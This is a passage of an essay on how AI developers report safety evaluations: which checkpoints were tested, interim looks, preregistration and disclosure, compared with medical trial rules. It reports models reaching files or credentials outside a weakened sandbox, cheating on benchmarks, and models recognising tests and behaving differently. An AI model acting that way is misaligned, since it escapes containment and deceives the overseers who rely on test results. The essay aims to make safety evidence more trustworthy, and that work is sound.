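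Disclosure by developers does not solve this problem. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* describes incidents from six months of training and evaluation. OpenAI called these initial findings, not a comprehensive account. A developer that looks harder for failures and publishes more of them will appear to have a worse record than one that does neither.

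The cases are not independent either, because three concern successive versions of Astra from one company, and the same few organisations did much of the testing. To estimate how often favourable results fail to hold, researchers would have to choose which results to follow before learning how they turned out, as Ioannidis did for medical claims. They could, for example, list every favourable safety result published in a given year, retest a random sample on the same checkpoints with fresh prompts, and count how many no longer held.

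## Reporting: what developers disclose and what a full account would contain

Nobody can properly retest a published safety result unless the developer has said which checkpoint produced it. Developers usually identify the checkpoint in the model's system card. The cards examined here are fairly clear about which version the main scores describe, but less clear about how many other versions the developer tested, what it changed after each test and why it stopped testing.

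### The dispute over o1

On 5 December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the company ran its standard refusal tests on the released version. But its tests for dangerous capabilities, and attacks by outside red-teamers, used what it called a near-final checkpoint. OpenAI said that the two versions had the same base model and that the training in between brought only incremental improvements, such as following instructions and formats better. It judged that the earlier results still applied.

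Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that the reported results were for a different model from the one OpenAI had released. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for knowledge a model gains in its main training, since training on formatting will not teach it subjects such as virology. The argument is weaker for tests that involve many steps and tools, because a model that follows instructions better may complete tasks it previously failed.

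A short extra test can check this kind of assumption. Suppose a near-final chatbot passes the 99-prompt test, which raises a reviewer's probability that it is safe from 0.5 to 0.925. The reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the last stage of training changed the chatbot so much that the pass is irrelevant. The probability that the released version is safe is then 0.9 × 0.925 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.88. If the released version refuses 20 fresh prompts, the probability rises back to about 0.93.

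### Which versions the current cards describe

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company tested checkpoints with full safety training, "helpful-only" checkpoints without safeguards or training against harmful answers, and the release candidate. Anthropic generally presents results for the released model. But it found that some checkpoints did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so it counted every checkpoint's scores in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. Many of those results come from whichever checkpoint scored highest.

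Choosing the highest score from several checkpoints tends to overstate a model's ability (the winner's curse), but in a test of dangerous capabilities this errs on the side of caution. If three checkpoints can each do 30% of the tasks in a 100-task hacking test, the highest score will average about 34%, and the developer will think the model slightly more dangerous than it is. For refusals, the cautious choice is the checkpoint that refused least often. Readers also need to know the number of checkpoints, because the highest score among thirty equally able ones would average about 39%. In describing its process, Anthropic says only that there were "multiple" checkpoints.

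Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports results from the final checkpoint with its safeguards unless it says otherwise. Anthropic bases its judgement of catastrophic risk on the release candidates and on trends during training. Trends can be useful evidence because a release candidate's sudden drop below its predecessors' scores may reflect chance or low effort rather than lower ability. Readers would need the earlier scores as well as the final one to check such a judgement.

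The model version matters even when the evidence is not a test score. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. A full account of such a survey would include which checkpoint the employees had used, how Anthropic chose the employees, and whether anyone changed their answer after a follow-up question.

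xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results for the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. Outside testers had an early checkpoint, on which they examined refusals and looked for deception and scheming. xAI doesn't report what they found or what it changed afterwards. The company's own figures also leave out something a reader would want. It gives the rate of harmful answers to a set of several thousand dangerous requests as 0.00. If the set had 3,000 requests, that figure could mean anything from no harmful answers to 14.

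"Version" should also cover how the model runs. Grok 4.20 can work alone or as several cooperating agents, and xAI ran most of its tests on the single-agent form. When users tried to jailbreak the model, it gave harmful answers 1% of the time in the single-agent form and 2% in the multi-agent form. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, experimental supporting software more than doubled performance without any change to the model.

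Outside testers often receive an earlier version because the final one may not be ready until shortly before release. Apollo, for example, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. This mismatch is fairly harmless for a capability test, because if the stronger version is not dangerous, the weaker one probably isn't either. But the early version would be a poor basis for conclusions about the released model's behaviour, because a less capable model can be more willing to break rules. Outside testers could do most of their work on an early version and repeat a small part of it on the release candidate.

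Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming by specialists, and assesses content safety and advanced capabilities separately. But when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025, it did not publish a model card until about three weeks later, so early users had the model before they could read an account of its tests.

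### Looks during training and corrections afterwards

OpenAI gives more information about what it does between checkpoints. In *How we measure alignment*, it explains that it tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the training. These checks are in effect interim analyses. If the developer keeps changing the training until the figures look good, a good final figure is partly the result of that selection, and readers would need to know how often the figures led to a change.

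Some developers now record changes made after publication. Anthropic (2026) lowered one of Opus 4.6's benchmark scores from 53.1% to 53.0% because an improved check had found three more instances of cheating. In the card for Opus 4.8, it corrected a test's stated limit of a million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to an unlimited budget. This correction changed no score, but it matters to anyone trying to repeat the test.

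A correction can also change a developer's overall conclusion. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents involved earlier models, so they cast doubt on the company's general grounds for confidence as well as on particular results.

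### Existing rules and proposals

Medicine has the most detailed rules for reporting repeated looks at data. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, was last revised in 2025, and many medical journals require authors to follow it. In 2020 Munyaradzi Dimairo and colleagues published an extension for adaptive trials, which allow planned changes in response to interim results. In June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, published E20, a draft guideline on adaptive trials.

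The closest equivalents for AI are newer. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in 2025 as a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, includes a chapter on safety for the most capable models. Canada's ministry for innovation, ISED, published advice from an international network of government evaluators in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

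| Document | Status | Versions and repeated runs | Interim looks and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT | Required by many journals | Important changes after the trial began | Interim analyses, stopping guidelines, why the trial ended |
| CONSORT extension | Recommended for adaptive trials | Planned changes and the changes made | Planned and actual timing of looks, criteria for decisions, interim results used |
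| ICH E20 | Draft guideline when published | Changes planned before the trial | Rules set in advance, with limits on false positives and attention to biased estimates |
| STREAM | Proposal | Versions tested and their relation to the released model, number of runs, uncertainty | No specific item on either |
| EU Code | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Versions offered and how they differ | Evaluations at chosen points in development, no specific stopping rule |
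| ISED | Proposal | Version, settings, confidence intervals | No specific item on either |

The AI documents cover some things that the medical ones don't. Under STREAM, developers should report which results would have overturned their conclusion and whether they preregistered them. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code must tell the EU's AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting a model's risks.

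But a developer could follow all of ISED's advice when reporting a checkpoint that passed and never mention one that failed. ISED asks for enough detail to interpret and repeat an evaluation, but a reader assessing a release decision also needs to know how many evaluations the developer tried. The CONSORT extension comes closer to requiring this, because authors must compare the looks at the data they planned with those they took.

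Binding law requires less detail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved. Neither law limits how many times a developer may test a model before releasing it. In the accord they signed at the White House in September, six companies pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules to follow.

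OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers recommendations for outside testing that the company hopes will inform standards. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers how to design, run and report safety tests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises the company's three priorities as defining what a test should measure before running it, checking AI graders against human judgement and reporting uncertainty. Anthropic also recommends documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. Neither Ryan nor Business Standard mentions any advice about checking interim results or when to stop testing.

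The advice on uncertainty would help readers of Anthropic's own announcements. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in which models could use files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to contain them). Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. If the scenarios are independent, the first two figures each have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so they do not show that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5. The improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be chance.

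### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording a plan before seeing the data, where nobody can change it unnoticed. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first participant. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcomes. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but registration may not be the only cause. Medical care had also improved, so new treatments may have had less to add.

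Registration does little if nobody compares the report with the plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter to the journal. Across the trials, researchers had added 357 outcomes without saying they were not in the original plan.

For an AI safety test, the most useful thing to preregister is the result that would stop the release. Mowshowitz raises this issue about Anthropic's biological tests of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work teams produced with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work produced with Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have crossed it. If a developer decides only after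 each test whether the score is high enough, scores can rise a long way without the developer ever declaring the threshold crossed.

A number is not enough if the test measures the wrong thing. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating safety evaluations as experiments and asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. A plan can answer both questions in advance. The criterion "The model will refuse at least 97% of requests" does not specify which requests, whether they come singly or in long conversations, or who decides what counts as a refusal.

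### A report on three checkpoints

Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the 99-prompt example tests three checkpoints, each on new prompts, and releases the third.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test date | 3 June | 24 June | 15 July |
| Role | Development only | Release candidate | Release candidate |
| Change since last test | None | Three weeks of training on coding | Retraining to repair refusals |
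| Planned prompts | 99 | 99 | 226 |
| Prompts run | 99 | 99 | 226, with a pause at 140 |
| Harmful answers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Decision | Continue training | Withhold and repair | Release |

The rest of the report could read as follows.

> The developer claims that checkpoint C gives harmful answers to fewer than 3% of dangerous requests. The claim covers single requests in English with the standard system prompt and output filter, but not longer conversations. On 1 June the developer recorded a plan to run 99 prompts on each checkpoint and release the first candidate that refused them all, but the plan did not say what would happen if a candidate failed. A was not a candidate, because more training was due whatever its score. On 26 June, after B failed, the developer recorded a second plan to test one repaired checkpoint on 226 new prompts and release it only if it refused every one. If C had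 failed, the developer would have released nothing from this training run. The repair used 600 new requests that appeared in no test, and the developer made only one repaired checkpoint, which it chose before testing. A server fault interrupted C's test at prompt 140, and the test resumed the next day before anyone had seen the answers. If B and C had each failed on 3% of requests, this procedure would have released one of them just under 5% of the time. C refused all 226 prompts, which gives an upper 95% limit of 1.3% for its failure rate. Only 75 prompts concerned weapons, for which the limit is 3.9%, so the developer does not claim that C meets the 3% requirement on weapons alone. Two people who did not know which checkpoint they were reading checked all of C's answers. C's written reasoning never mentioned a test. The developer also gave the prompts to a copy of C that it had retrained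 to fail on about 3% of dangerous requests, and the copy gave seven harmful answers, where about 6.8 were expected. This suggests that the copy did not behave more safely because it was being tested, but C may have detected signs of a test that the copy missed. The developer will withdraw the claim and test again if it changes the weights, system prompt or filter, finds test prompts in the training data, learns that C recognised the test, or if reviewers find 12 or more harmful answers in a random sample of 1,000 dangerous requests from real use.

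C needed 226 prompts because B's test had used up most of the permitted 5% chance of false reassurance. A chatbot that fails 3% of the time had a 4.9% chance of passing B's test, which left only 0.1 percentage points for C. If the developer had planned for two candidates from the start, 121 prompts for each would have been enough. Failing to plan for a second attempt makes it harder for a good model to pass that attempt, because a chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time has a 55% chance of refusing all 121 prompts but only a 32% chance of refusing all 226.

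Readers who do not think B's test should affect the evidence about C can use the counts instead. If a safe chatbot fails 0.5% of the time and an unsafe one 3%, C's clean run favours "safe" by about 314 to 1. But if there was a 5% chance that any chatbot, safe or unsafe, would recognise the whole batch and refuse everything, the ratio falls to about 7 to 1. The paragraph on the test's validity therefore matters more than the 127 prompts added to the original 99.

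In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. Developers should therefore report how often a model seemed to recognise a test and what they know about whether this improves or worsens its results.

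The threshold of 12 harmful answers in real use is high enough that a chatbot with a low failure rate would rarely reach it by chance. One that fails 0.5% of the time would reach it in about one such sample in 200, while one that fails 3% of the time would almost always reach it. The developer would have to sample requests as users sent them, before any filter removed the difficult ones, and reviewers would have to check the answers users received.

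The report does not claim that the repair worked. Business Standard's account of Anthropic's advice distinguishes tests of how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change affected its behaviour. To support that claim, the developer could also give C's 226 prompts to B. If B still fails on 3% of requests, it should give about seven harmful answers. If B also refuses all 226, the new prompts may have been easier than the old ones, or B's three failures may have been bad luck.

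### Cost, secrecy and unplanned testing

Reporting every run takes time, though much less than doing the runs, since the developer's computers already record them. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises developers' reports but accepts that getting models to show their full abilities and holding companies accountable would take more resources than better explanations. A developer that runs hundreds of automatic tests on every checkpoint could reasonably describe in full only those that could have affected the release, and give the number and range of the others. ISED likewise suggests that the amount of disclosure should depend on a system's risk and potential impact.

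Cost is a better objection to repeating the tests themselves. Running another 226 prompts through a chatbot may cost very little, but a study in which teams of biologists work with a model for days can't be repeated for every checkpoint. In that case, the developer can report that it tested one version and explain why it expects the result to carry over, as OpenAI did for o1. A cheaper test of both versions would show whether anything obvious had changed.

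Developers also have legitimate secrets. A competitor could learn something about how a company trains its models from the number of checkpoints and the changes between them. A developer could avoid revealing much by labelling the checkpoints A, B and C and describing each change in general terms. An outside reviewer can read the full version and say whether the public one leaves out anything important. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed this approach for Opus 4.6, using an unredacted report and other materials from Anthropic.

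Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during the publication process. But a veto can distort the record even when the published reviews are unaltered, because readers cannot tell how many others were blocked. If the company announced each review when commissioning it, as researchers register trials before they begin, readers could notice when one was missing. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms to govern their future work with Anthropic.

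Publishing test prompts could spread the dangerous information or working jailbreaks that some of them contain. Developers could also train on the published prompts, which would make the test useless. ISED recommends withholding such material from the public, sharing some of it with trusted institutions, and describing how the evaluators built and checked the data set. It also argues that evaluators need to keep back a large share of their questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training data.

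The developer can report the three checkpoints in full without publishing the prompts. To prove that it fixed the prompts in advance, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file before the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If the file also contains a long random string, outsiders cannot discover the prompts by guessing. An auditor who later receives the file can recalculate the hash to confirm that the file is the original. The hash does not prove that the developer kept the prompts out of training. The developer could also have registered several files and revealed only the most convenient one, so the auditor would need the full list of registrations.

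Some testing cannot follow a plan. Red-teamers learn from one attack how to design the next, and OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to do the same. Developers limited to preregistered tests would miss many of the failures these methods find. OpenAI checks the agents' findings and turns some of them into fixed tests that it can give to several models. This is a good approach because a fixed test can measure how common a problem is once exploration has found it.

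Preregistration is also less important for bad news than for reassuring results, which need protection from selective reporting. If a red-teamer gets the chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the developer should act on it whether or not anyone had planned the attack. A developer can explore freely on A, B and other checkpoints, provided it holds back one batch of prompts until it has chosen the release candidate, runs them once on that candidate, and reports the result.
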